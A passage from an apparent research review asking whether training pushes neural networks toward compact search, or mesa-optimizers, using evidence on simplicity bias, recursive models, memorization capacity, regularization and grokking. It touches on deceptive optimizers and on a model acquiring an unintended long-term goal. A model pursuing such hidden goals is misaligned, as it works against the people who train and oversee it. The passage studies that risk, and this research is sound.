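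Besides making an exception for tasks like randomized mazes, Vendrov limits his conclusion in three ways. He argues only against search in the narrow sense, so gradient descent could still produce networks that steer toward an outcome they represent internally, much as a thermostat compares the current temperature with the desired one. He also thinks that future training methods might put more pressure on description length, for instance if many distant computers trained a model together over slow connections. Finally, he describes what happens by default, whereas Hubinger used his construction with minimal circuits to ask whether one can rule out a deceptive optimizer in every case.

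He argues from plausibility that search is a poor use of computation, and he offers no measurements of trained networks. The theorems in this section don't provide such measurements either, because they concern what a network can represent and not which of the available policies training finds.

### Networks that reuse their weights

Vendrov agreed with Wentworth that search can call itself in a recurrent network, and researchers have since built small networks that run in a loop. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (Wang et al., 2025) has 27 million weights in two four-layer networks that run repeatedly and feed each other. It learned to solve hard puzzles from about 1,000 examples per task. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced it with the Tiny Recursive Model, a single two-layer network with 5 to 7 million weights.

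The network holds the question *x*, a proposed answer *y* and a set of numbers *z* for intermediate work. It updates *z* six times, each time using *x*, *y* and *z*, and then updates *y* using *y* and *z*. Three of these cycles make one improvement step, and the network performs up to 16 steps. Each step applies 42 layers, so a full run of 16 steps applies 672, although the network stores only two.

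On Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of difficult Sudoku puzzles with 1,000 training examples and 423,000 test puzzles, Jolicoeur-Martineau compared several versions.

| Version | Weights | Layers applied per step | Test puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 24 | 55.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 5 million | 42 | 87.4% |
| With separate networks for *y* and *z* | 10 million | 42 | 82.4% |
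| With four layers and fewer repetitions | 10 million | 48 | 79.5% |
| With two layers and far fewer repetitions | 5 million | 12 | 73.7% |

The two versions with 10 million weights did worse than the one with 5 million, although they applied as many layers or more. For puzzles like these, a short program repeated many times can generalize better than a longer one that does a similar amount of computation. With so few training examples, a larger network may also overfit, learning details of the training puzzles that don't carry over to new ones. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) also cites overfitting to explain why the design keeps a running average of the weights during training. Without that average, the score fell to 79.9 percent.

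The smaller model also beat the larger one outside Sudoku, by smaller margins. On hard mazes, accuracy rose from 75 percent with the larger model to 85 percent with the smaller. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a visual rule from a few examples, *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) gives 40.3 percent for the larger model and 44.6 percent for the smaller. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that the smaller model scored higher than most large language models at the time.

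It is less clear which part of the loop matters. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, analyzed the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Training it over many improvement steps instead of one raised its accuracy from 19 to 39 percent, while the repetitions within each step added only about three points, from 35.7 to 39.0. Jolicoeur-Martineau got a much larger benefit from the inner repetitions in a smaller model, but only after changing the training method. The earlier method sent the error signal back through just the last two updates. Sending it back through a full cycle raised the smaller model's Sudoku score from 56.5 to 87.4 percent. Both versions had the same number of weights and applied the same number of layers, so a network may be large enough to hold a good loop that a particular training method doesn't find.

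These experiments test an easier case than the one the compression argument needs, because the designers built the loop into the architecture. The argument predicts that training will produce a search without anyone designing for it. It is also unclear whether the trained networks search in the narrow sense, since they keep one proposed answer and revise it. A separate output estimates whether the current answer is correct, but the training procedure uses that estimate to decide when to move on to the next training example, not to choose among candidates.

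In later designs, the process looks even less like comparing options. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes several, including one that trains the loop to settle into stable states that are solutions. Such a network would work more like Gauss-Jordan elimination, repeating a fixed procedure until it reaches the answer. It would be a short program with a long running time, as the compression argument predicts, but it might have no explicit objective. It could still weigh alternatives somewhere within *z*, and test scores can't show whether it does.

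## How strongly training prefers simple functions

Even if a network has room for a short program, training may not find it among everything else the weights could encode. The third premise of the compression argument is that training favors short policies strongly enough to matter. Researchers have tested how strong this preference is without an added penalty to create it.

### The volume argument

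Wentworth based the third premise on the claim that short policies fill more of the space of weight settings. Training usually starts from random weights and improves them in small steps, so if two functions fit the data equally well but one fills a billion times as much of that space, training will probably lead to that one.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, put this argument in mathematical form. Their "parameter-function map" is the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the weights. Drawing on earlier work about programs and probability, they argue that random weights produce a function *f* with a probability of at most

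2^(−*a* × *K*(*f*) + *b*),

where *K*(*f*) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on the function. If *a* is 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the upper limit.

The limit relies on giving likely outcomes short labels. A function that turns up 1 percent of the time needs a label of only about seven bits. Carlsmith suspected that the result was nearly trivial, because you can make such labels for any distribution over weights. But Valle Pérez and colleagues add the condition that the map from weights to functions has a short description. A short program can then turn the label back into the function, so a function that random weights often produce must have a short program.

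Under the formula, functions with a large share of the weight settings are simple, but a simple function may still have a tiny share. The compression argument works only if simple functions have a large share, since it goes from the short description of a search to the claim that training will find it. The formula also doesn't prove that any particular network favors some functions over others. That question needs experiments.

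### Counting functions in a small network

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven yes/no inputs, one yes/no output and two hidden layers of 40 neurons. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible functions. They drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. They measured a function's complexity by writing out its 128 outputs in order and applying a Lempel-Ziv method, which shortens a string by exploiting repeated patterns.

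All the common functions had low complexity. Their frequencies closely followed the formula 1/(88.7 × *r*) for the *r*-th most common function. By this formula, the most common function would take up about 1 percent of the weight settings, and the rarest less than one part in 10^40. Most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion samples include only the more frequent functions.

A function this small can always be described in little more than 128 bits by listing its answers. The maze search took about 4,000 bits, so an experiment of this size can't show a network choosing a search over a table. The Lempel-Ziv measure also fails to detect many short programs. It would hardly shorten a million binary digits of π, although a short program can compute them. The choices a search makes may look just as irregular, in which case the measure would give high complexity scores to policies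 that are simple in the sense used by the compression argument.

Valle Pérez and colleagues also tested a four-layer image network on 1,000 small photographs, this time estimating how densely the boundaries between the network's answers are packed. Labelings with fewer boundaries were again more probable.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the bias. They used the same seven-input functions and ten-layer networks with the tanh activation function, in which drawing the initial weights from a wider range weakens the preference for simple functions. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested it on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit any set of 64 training answers, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance. The networks with the strong bias did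 much better than those with the weak one when the correct function was simple, but both did poorly when it was very complex.

Even with the weak bias, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If a function of *K* bits has a probability proportional to 2^−*K*, the 2^*K* functions of that complexity together have the same probability whatever *K* is. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8*K*), functions of 110 bits are together about a million times as likely as functions of 10 bits, although each one is much less likely. Mingard and colleagues found that the probability fell at close to 2^−*K* in the strongly biased networks, while the others mostly produced complex functions.

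Their tests on images of digits and objects, with 1,000 and 5,000 training images, gave similar results. A wider spread of initial weights increased both the complexity of random networks and the errors of trained ones. But the researchers don't claim that this bias explains the largest systems. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases that the training algorithm adds.

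### Simple for which network?

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, studied untrained networks to separate the effects of a network's design from those of training. They drew random weights and evaluated each network on a grid of points, usually with only two inputs so that they could display the function as a picture. They measured how rapidly the output fluctuates, the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and how well it compresses with a Lempel-Ziv method.

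How simple the functions were depended heavily on the network's design. In networks built from ReLUs, neurons that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, virtually all random weights gave simple functions, at any depth and with weights of any size. With tanh or sine neurons, complexity rose sharply with depth and with larger weights. Residual connections and layer normalization, two standard components of transformers, lower complexity, while multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, raises it. The researchers also had untrained copies of the language model GPT-2 generate 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens each. The sequences were fairly repetitive, and how repetitive they were depended on the type of neuron.

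Teney and colleagues conclude that each network design favors a particular level of complexity, which need not be low, and that popular designs are popular partly because their level suits real data. This supports the compression argument less than a preference for the shortest program would, because a preference for a particular level does not favor shortening a policy that is already below that level.

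They also ran an experiment that separates short programs from functions that are simple in their sense. The network received several whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the correct answer depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by 10, 7 or 4. The program is equally short in all three cases, but the answers alternate faster when the divisor is smaller. A ReLU network solved only the version with 10. In the other two, it learned the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other kinds of neuron solved all three after the researchers adjusted them to favor more complex functions. The speed at which the answers alternate predicted the ReLU network's success, and the length of the program did not.

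Planning problems can produce functions of this kind. In the environment Dong and colleagues constructed, the best policy has a short program but switches between its two actions about two million times as the state goes from 0 to 1. A bias toward slowly varying functions would work against such a policy, whether or not the network computed it by searching.

Transformers may have an even stronger bias toward simple functions. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of how networks learn parity (whether the number of 1s among certain inputs is odd), cites a finding that transformers favor simple functions so strongly that researchers can construct noisy data sets on which they fail. Researchers also use "simple" to mean several things other than short program length. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists varying slowly, having few straight pieces and being learned early in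 training, and notes that these are not equivalent.

In a second experiment, Teney and colleagues trained networks on pictures of handwritten digits next to a colored band, where either the digit or the color was enough to predict the correct answer. Networks that favored low complexity relied on the color, and those that favored a medium level were best at reading the digits. Pressure toward simplicity led the networks to use the easiest cue that worked, which is closer to a heuristic than to a search.

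### Does gradient descent follow the volume?

Sampling random weights shows which functions take up the most weight space, but training might not find functions in proportion to the space they take up. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared how likely two variants of gradient descent were to find each function with how likely random sampling would be expected to find it. The probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter. They couldn't include ordinary gradient descent because it never fit all the training data in this task.

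Later groups reached opposite results, which Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tried to reconcile in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. Peleg and Hein had drawn random weights until a network classified every training image correctly. These networks did worse on new images than networks trained by gradient descent, but the method is so slow that Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images in two categories. Yang and colleagues used a simulation technique from physics with much more data, and found that typical solutions were often as good as trained ones or better.

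Random guessing could not have covered the range in between, because a network whose answers had nothing to do with the labels would get 32 two-way labels right about once in 4.3 billion attempts, and 600 ten-way labels once in 10^600. Pakman and colleagues instead estimated how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. A program moved through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time. Each time it reached a combination of accuracies, it raised its estimate for that combination, which made it less likely to return there. Once it visited all the combinations about equally often, the estimates showed how common each one was.

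The experiment used 30, 300 and 600 training images of digits or clothing. The advantage of gradient descent over a typical random solution generally shrank as the training set grew. With very little data, gradient descent contributes a useful preference of its own, and with more data the volumes explain more of the result. This supports the step from volume to training in Wentworth's version of the compression argument. It doesn't support his step from short descriptions to large volumes, because the experiment measured accuracy, not length. Even 600 images is also a tiny amount of data compared with what a language model is trained on.

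### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics based on the work of Sumio Watanabe, measures volume directly. It asks how quickly the set of good weight settings shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. If *ε* is the error that one is willing to tolerate, the volume of settings within that tolerance is roughly proportional to

*ε*^*λ*,

apart from a factor that changes much more slowly. The exponent *λ* is the learning coefficient. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^*λ*, so it takes another *λ* bits to specify the weights well enough. If a model has *d* weights and all of them matter independently, *λ* is *d*/2. Redundant weights make it smaller.

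A neuron with one incoming weight, *a*, and two outgoing weights, *b* and *c*, turns an input *x* into the outputs *abx* and *acx*. Both outputs are close to zero if *a* is close to zero, whatever *b* and *c* are, so *λ* is 1/2. Any other pair of outputs requires both *ab* and *ac* to be right, so *λ* is 1. The tolerance shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. With a million examples, specifying the zero function takes about 10 bits and specifying any other function takes about 20, so the zero function takes up roughly a thousand times as much volume in weight space.

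In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connect the coefficient to description length. They imagine sending a data set as a description of a model followed by the data, encoded with the model's help. For *n* examples, this message is about *λ* log *n* longer than the shortest possible one, so simplicity can be compared with accuracy. Suppose one solution has a coefficient 1,000 lower than another but needs 0.01 more bits per example. With a million examples, the simpler solution saves about 20,000 bits on the model and uses 10,000 more on the data, so its message is shorter. With ten million, it saves about 23,000 bits and uses 100,000 more, so its message is longer. On this accounting, a network that does even slightly better by searching will have the shorter message given enough data, however complex it is. The coefficient therefore matters only when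 policies perform almost equally well.

The researchers estimated the coefficient for Pythia, a family of language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, at many points during training. They compared these estimates with how coarsely they could round the weights before performance dropped by a fixed amount. Models with higher estimates generally tolerated less compression, and for rounding the relationship was linear over much of training. Nobody knows the true coefficient of a large transformer, so the estimates can't be checked directly.

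A low coefficient doesn't imply a short program. Urdshals and colleagues explain that code lengths are relative to the model, because a solution counts as simple if it takes up a lot of that model's weight space. The same function can therefore have a different coefficient in a different architecture. The difference between the coefficient and program length is clearest for loops, because a feedforward network stores every repetition separately, and each one can add to the coefficient. A large collection of rules that work with imprecise weights could have a lower coefficient than a short search with a long loop. The coefficient can help to distinguish a memorized solution from a general one, which needs fewer weights, but it may not distinguish a search from a compact set of rules, since both are general.

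### Do larger networks find simpler functions?

Part of the original case for compression was that a network of limited size has to use its capacity well, but that reason seems to weaken as networks grow. Hubinger's answer is based on double descent, in which a network's error on new data first falls as the network gets larger, then rises near the size at which it can barely fit its training data, and then falls again. The error can keep falling well past that size. In one comparison in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that did best on new data had about 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest one that could fit the training data.

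Hubinger thinks larger models do better partly because they learn simpler functions. A network that can barely fit the data has few ways of doing so, and these may all be contorted. A much larger network has many ways, including simple ones, so training can favor a simple one. Hubinger also regards mesa-optimizers as simple, compressed policies, so on this view larger models are more likely to be mesa-optimizers.

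The bias toward simple functions seems to survive as networks grow, without getting stronger. In experiments on small networks, Mingard and colleagues discarded all functions above a certain complexity. Raising that ceiling beyond the complexity of the correct function made hardly any difference to the strongly biased networks, so being able to represent more complicated functions did them little harm. But Teney and colleagues found that making a network wider had no effect on the complexity of the functions it computes with random weights, and Valle Pérez and colleagues expected each function's probability to change little once a network is large enough to express every function. A larger network might still end up with a simpler function, because it can express more functions that fit the data.

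Vendrov accepted that training favors simpler functions in large networks but doubted that "simpler" meant a shorter program. He thought gradient descent finds functions with a low norm, which roughly means they vary no more than the data require. A function can have a low norm but a long description, or the reverse. The smoothest curve through 1,000 random points takes about 1,000 numbers to describe, while a function that is 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones takes a line of code but jumps at every step. The ReLU network's failure on remainders fits Vendrov's account better than Hubinger's.

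He also asked what short description GPT-3 could have, given its 175 billion weights. A commenter replied that "short" was relative, since a network might use hundreds of gigabytes to memorize its training data and, by the volume argument, training would still disfavor any further detail.

Vendrov answered with a counterexample, a model that only multiplies its input by a square matrix. In general, the model's behavior has no description shorter than the matrix itself. Some matrices behave more simply because they send different inputs to the same output and so lose information. Vendrov granted that each of these simpler behaviors takes up more volume than any one of the more complex behaviors. But a random matrix almost certainly doesn't lose information, so he considered the pressure toward short descriptions "infinitesimal".

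The commenter had already conceded that the claim fails if every model counts as a separate behavior and descriptions have to be exact. The claim needs many models that behave in approximately the same way, which a single matrix doesn't provide. The formula of Valle Pérez and colleagues has the same requirement, since it applies only if different weights can produce the same function. The neuron with three weights meets this requirement with one shared weight, which gives the zero function a thousandfold advantage. If each of the two outputs depended only on its own weight, *λ* would be 1 for every pair of outputs, and the zero function would have no advantage. Networks with several layers multiply weights together, so the single-matrix counterexample doesn't apply to them. But the shared weight favors a neuron that does nothing, which is weaker than favoring short programs in general.

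### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith tried to estimate how many weights a simpler goal would save in a large model. He assumes a model with a trillion weights that uses at most 1 percent of them to represent concepts as complex as "honesty" and has at least 10,000 such concepts, so each concept takes at most about a million weights. If the simplest possible goal took one weight, a model that pursued it and had no concept of honesty would save 999,999 weights, or about a millionth of the total. He thinks even this figure is too generous, because any capable model has to understand honesty whether or not it values it. A simpler goal would then save only the difference in weights between using one concept and using another as a goal, which he had earlier calculated to be at most about 50.

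Fifty weights are a negligible share of the model's capacity. But if each weight stands for one bit and each bit halves the probability, roughly as in the small networks of Mingard and colleagues, the simpler goal is 2^50, or about 10^15, times as likely. Mingard and colleagues measured this rate on functions of about 128 bits, and it could be very different in a model with a trillion weights. The same uncertainty affects the comparison between the delivery robot's search and its rules.

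Carlsmith doesn't assume that a model's probability is proportional to its simplicity. He also points out that one reason to expect a simplicity bias doesn't apply to goals. A bias toward simple functions may help networks predict the world because patterns in the world tend to be simple, but there is no true goal that a network could find by guessing simple ones.

Carlsmith also considers what very strong pressure toward simplicity would imply. Suppose "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal for a model that already understands physics. If training selected strongly enough for simplicity, and the path it took did not affect the result, a system trained only to collect gold coins could end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, even though hydrogen played no part in its training. He is skeptical of such predictions, partly because he doubts that the path can be ignored.

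## Whether large networks run short of parameters

A bias toward simple functions is one source of the pressure that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019, and a network's limited size is another. A network with a fixed number of weights, or parameters, can represent functions only up to some level of complexity. Training that selects for performance will therefore "squeeze out" as much as the weights allow, and a shorter policy leaves more of them free for other things. This pressure would exist even if gradient descent had no built-in preference for simplicity, but only where weights are scarce. The largest networks now have more than a trillion weights, and whether those are scarce depends on how much each one can store and how much there is to learn.

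### What a weight can store

Random data give the cleanest measurement because they contain no patterns, so a network can predict them only by memorizing. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Specifying one of 2,048 tokens takes 11 bits, so each sequence contains 704 bits. They then calculated how many bits it would take to send the sequences to someone who has the trained network and can use its predictions. If the network gives the correct token a probability of one half, one bit is enough to specify it, and the network has supplied the other ten.

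As the data set grew, the total number of memorized bits rose and then leveled off. In networks with 100,000 to 20 million weights, this maximum was roughly proportional to the number of weights, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits, so the extra digits stored almost nothing.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information networks can store. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained networks on short biographies in varied wording. Specifying these details for one person takes about 47 bits. The networks stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact came up 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it came up 100 times. Several architectures reached 2 bits per weight. Rounding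 the weights to 8 bits after training did not reduce the amount stored, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that recalls every fact in a random set without error. For every set of 1,560 facts or more, the network stored between 2.0 and 2.2 bits per weight. Counting only the layer that does the processing would give a much higher figure, about 150 bits per weight for 49,920 facts, because that layer needed only 4,617 weights. But 99 percent of the network's weights were in the lists of numbers it keeps for every item the facts mention.

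*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.0 bits for an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a finished language model. This is a lower limit because the training was short and the measure doesn't count sequences that the adapter learned only partly. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to small two-layer transformers and got only 0.785 bits.

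Gradient descent may miss weight settings that store more, so the true capacity could be higher than these measurements. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that, apart from logarithmic factors, √*N* weights are enough to memorize *N* facts. At that rate, a thousand weights would hold a million arbitrary yes/no answers, which requires about a thousand bits per weight, but hardware stores each weight in only 16 or 32. In practice, 2 to 4 bits per weight is a reasonable estimate of what a well-trained transformer can store.

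### Large for one maze, small for the internet

The list of moves through the 100,000-step maze took about 158,500 bits. A network with a million weights stores 3.6 million bits at the rate of Morris and colleagues and about 785,000 at the rate of Song and Ye. The list fits easily at either rate, so limited capacity would not push training to replace it with a search. If a search emerged anyway, the cause would have to be a bias toward simple functions. Even at the higher rate, though, the network could store the lists for only 22 mazes of this size.

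A language model, by contrast, can be far too small to store its training text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model from Meta's Llama 3 family, released in 2024, with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, which is about one bit per 520 training tokens. They estimate the training text at around 7 terabytes, about 1,900 times as much as the model can store. Their figure for the text is low, since it allows less than 4 bits per token, and a plain list of the tokens at 16 bits each would take 30 terabytes.

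Larger models narrow the gap but don't close it. The largest open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) used in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) has 1.6 trillion weights. If it trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, it could store 5.8 trillion bits, about a tenth of the 7 terabytes.

These measurements also strengthen the case against a lookup table. The table of next tokens for ten trillion tokens of text is ten times too big for a trillion-weight network at 16 bits per weight, and about 44 times too big at 3.6 bits.

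Comparing file sizes exaggerates the shortage, however, because most text isn't worth storing word for word. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain about 20.5 billion words but fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit into a model with 7 billion weights. But such a model also trains on a lot of less useful text. In one of their experiments, networks stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge when seven of every eight training tokens were junk as they did without junk, even though they saw each useful fact 100 times. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text shrank the reduction to a factor of 2. With 1,000 exposures per fact and no marker, the reduction was only a factor of 1.3.

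Li found signs that even the largest models are short of space for facts. Li tested models on 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, and the share answered correctly rose with the logarithm of the number of weights, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion. Even the largest models can't reliably name the field of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations and one real piece of their work. Li also compared 100 open-weight models and found that newer ones knew about as much as older ones of the same size. On reasoning benchmarks, by contrast, performance per weight has doubled about every three and a half months, by one estimate. Li argues that better training can find shorter procedures, but a model has to store facts such as the year an obscure contest began, because they can't be derived.

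Part of the link with size comes from how the questions were selected. Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one got right, which favors questions that larger models answer better. The comparison between old and new models of the same size depends less on this filter, so it is better evidence that facts are hard to compress.

If there is always another fact to store, then weights are scarce in a language model of any current size, and weights saved on a procedure can hold facts instead. This is the best case for the 2019 argument about capacity, because the pressure toward short procedures would then persist in networks with trillions of weights. But that pressure may be very weak. In the delivery robot example, searching took 40,000 fewer bits than a set of rules, which is enough space for about 850 of the invented people in the biographies. At 2 bits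 per weight, a model with 8 billion weights has room for more than 300 million such people. Scarcity would thus favor search only to the extent that storing facts about another 850 obscure people improves the model's predictions, and each of those facts rarely comes up.

### Two predictions about size

If the capacity argument is right, search should become less common as networks grow. A small network can do well only by finding a compact algorithm, while a large one has room for many heuristics and memorized facts. The same 2019 paper also contains the opposite prediction. Hubinger and colleagues call the set of algorithms a network could end up running its "algorithmic range," and they argue that a wider range makes a mesa-optimizer more likely, because training can't find an algorithm that the network can't represent. Their examples are recurrent networks and networks with an external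 memory, but adding weights widens the range too. Hubinger's reading of double descent also suggests that larger networks are more likely to search.

The maze example shows how both predictions can be right. In a feedforward network, flooding the maze layer by layer took about 50 million bits, or 14 million weights at 3.6 bits each, however many mazes the network has to solve. Lists of moves take about 44,000 weights per maze, or 44 million for 1,000 training mazes. With that many mazes, a network with 1 million weights can hold neither, so it will have to rely on rules that work some of the time. A network with 20 million weights can hold the flood but not the lists. One with 100 million can hold both, so limited capacity no longer favors either. Limited capacity therefore favors search only in networks that are large enough to search but too small to memorize the answers.

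The range of network sizes that can hold the flood but not the lists can be wide or empty. With 100 mazes instead of 1,000, the lists need only 4.4 million weights, no more than the flood needs, so the range is empty. A recurrent network that stores the flood layer once needs about 140 weights for it, so the range is very wide even for a few mazes. All of this assumes that a weight holds as many bits when it encodes an algorithm as when it stores random data, which the capacity experiments don't test.

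### What networks of different sizes learn

Experiments that vary network size support both predictions, but for different kinds of solution. Small networks can learn a compact rule without first memorizing the answers, while internal planning appears mainly in larger networks.

Morris and colleagues repeated their measurements on web text, where a network can do better by learning general patterns. Larger networks memorized more about individual passages, and networks of the same size memorized less as the data set grew. On the larger data sets, predictions about new text began to improve only once the data exceeded the network's capacity. One explanation they mention is that a network that can't store every passage separately has to share information between passages, as the 2019 argument predicts.

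Song and Ye tested division modulo a prime number, a task that has a short exact rule. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 2 is 5, because 2 × 5 = 10 and 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. They trained small transformers, whose widths varied up to a hundredfold, on half of all possible divisions and tested them on the other half. For the prime 113, the training set has 6,328 divisions, and a table of their answers takes about 43,000 bits. At 0.785 bits per weight, a network needs about 55,000 weights to store that table.

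The smallest networks learned nothing useful in the time allowed. The first to master both the training and the test division problems were slightly too small to store the full table of answers, so they must have found a more compact solution. Some networks with more than enough room for the table also learned the rule straight away, so capacity alone did not decide the outcome. Much larger networks memorized the answers first and worked out the rule only later, a delay known as grokking.

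The researchers attribute this to speed. The time a network takes to memorize random answers depends on how much of its capacity they fill. According to their fitted formula, memorizing answers that fill half the capacity takes about 3,100 passes through the data, while filling a tenth takes about 37. A network with only a little room to spare therefore memorizes slowly and learns the rule first. The network size at which memorizing became faster than learning the rule correlated closely with the size at which the delay began, although the delay consistently began in networks about a third smaller. So limited capacity can favor a compact solution well before a network is full. The tasks were tiny, though, and the rule for modular division isn't a search, because a network can compute the answer without comparing candidates.

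Being short of space doesn't guarantee that training finds the compact solution. Basareh and colleagues also tested facts that follow a pattern, such as pairs in which each person is the other's sibling, or chains in which the mother of someone's parent is that person's grandmother. A network can store half of each pair and derive the rest. With 360 or more facts, networks needed less width than for random facts, but only when the researchers tuned the whole training procedure, including its penalty on large weights. When they tuned only the learning rate and the number of examples per step, the networks needed the same width as for random facts.

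A large network may also finish training before it uses its full capacity to memorize. *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) compares models that write graphs as sequences of tokens, over a 43-fold range of sizes. A small model trained on 128 tokens per weight reached a memorization score of 0.32, while a model with 3.4 times as many weights, trained on only 9 tokens per weight, reached 0.20. The number of training steps, not the number of weights, limited how much the larger model memorized.

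The evidence for the opposite prediction comes from language models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied five models of the Qwen-3 family with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The models had to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", so a model must settle on the noun before it can choose between "a" and "an". All five models were good at sentences that needed "a", the more common word. The two smallest wrote "a" every time, and only the largest chose "an" more than 80 percent of the time when it was needed. In a similar task, the smaller models could do the subtraction but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so their errors didn't simply come from not knowing the answer.

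The researchers then found features, patterns of activity that each correspond to one concept, for the planned word that were active before the model wrote the article. Switching these features off made the models worse at choosing "an", and amplifying them fivefold corrected many of the mistakes. The models with 4 and 8 billion weights had a weaker form of the same mechanism, and such features were rarely active in the smallest.

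Longer plans were rare. In the larger models, amplifying the features for a different rhyme often changed the last word of a couplet's second line, but the words leading up to it didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the original ones. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, did adapt the rest of the line to the rhyme it had chosen. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also found that whether planning affects a model's output depends on the model's scale and architecture, and that a model can contain information about its later words without using it to plan.

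Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning takes a lot of machinery, so a model learns it only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce its errors. If they are right, a shortage of weights discourages planning, because a small model does better to use its weights elsewhere. For planning, the results favor the prediction that networks need plenty of weights, but they don't show search in the narrow sense. A model that represents one planned word and fits the article to it may never have compared that word with others.

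The results also don't show the few general-purpose parts that Wentworth expected. Hanna and Ameisen found separate mechanisms for choosing articles and for writing couplets, and they call the models' planning abilities piecemeal. Planning appeared first on common tasks, and larger models could plan on more tasks. Within this family of models, extra weights seem to have added more special-purpose planning mechanisms, as one would expect of a network that accumulates heuristics.

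## Regularization and the choice between memorizing and computing

Hubinger and colleagues listed three sources of pressure toward short descriptions: a preference for simple functions, a shortage of weights, and regularization. Regularization is an explicit penalty or constraint that developers add to training to discourage complex solutions. Developers can strengthen it or switch it off, so researchers can test its effects directly.

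### What the usual penalties charge for

The most common penalty is weight decay, also known as L2 regularization. It adds to the training error a term proportional to the sum of the squared weights. In practice, each training update shrinks every weight by a small percentage. At 0.1 percent per update, a weight that has no effect on the training error halves in about 700 updates. L1 regularization uses the sum of the weights' absolute values instead.

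Suppose a network can produce the same output with one weight of 1 or with ten weights of 0.1. The L1 penalty is 1 in both cases. The L2 penalty, used in weight decay, is 1 for the single weight but only 0.1 for the ten. Weight decay therefore favors spreading a computation over many weights, while L1 tends to push small weights to zero.

Neither the L1 nor the L2 penalty measures description length. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights 0.1 and 0.02234. Both penalties are lower for the second weight because it is smaller, but as a fraction it is 1117/50,000, which takes much longer to write down than 1/10. In principle, a network could store an entire body of text in the digits of a single weight, and L1 and L2 would penalize only that weight's size.

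Weight sharing constrains several parts of a network to use the same weights. If every pixel of a 100-by-100 image had its own connection to every point of an equally large output, the layer would need 100 million weights. A layer that applies one pattern of nine weights at every position needs only nine. A standard transformer doesn't share weights between layers, so a loop that runs through 50 layers needs 50 copies of its weights, and weight decay penalizes every copy. The penalty therefore depends partly on running time, which discourages a long search even if its program is short.

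Musat's theorem links the size of the weights to program length, but only for networks that loop and whose weights cannot store information in extra digits, and ordinary training meets neither condition.

### A table and an algorithm in the same network

Grokking, in which a network memorizes its training answers and only much later learns the rule behind them, is a clear laboratory case of a table competing with an algorithm. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. A table of the training answers takes about 26,000 bits. The network has about 227,000 weights, enough to store the table even at the lowest storage rate researchers have measured, so limited capacity did not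 force it to learn the rule.

The network soon got every training example right and nearly every unseen pair wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100 percent.

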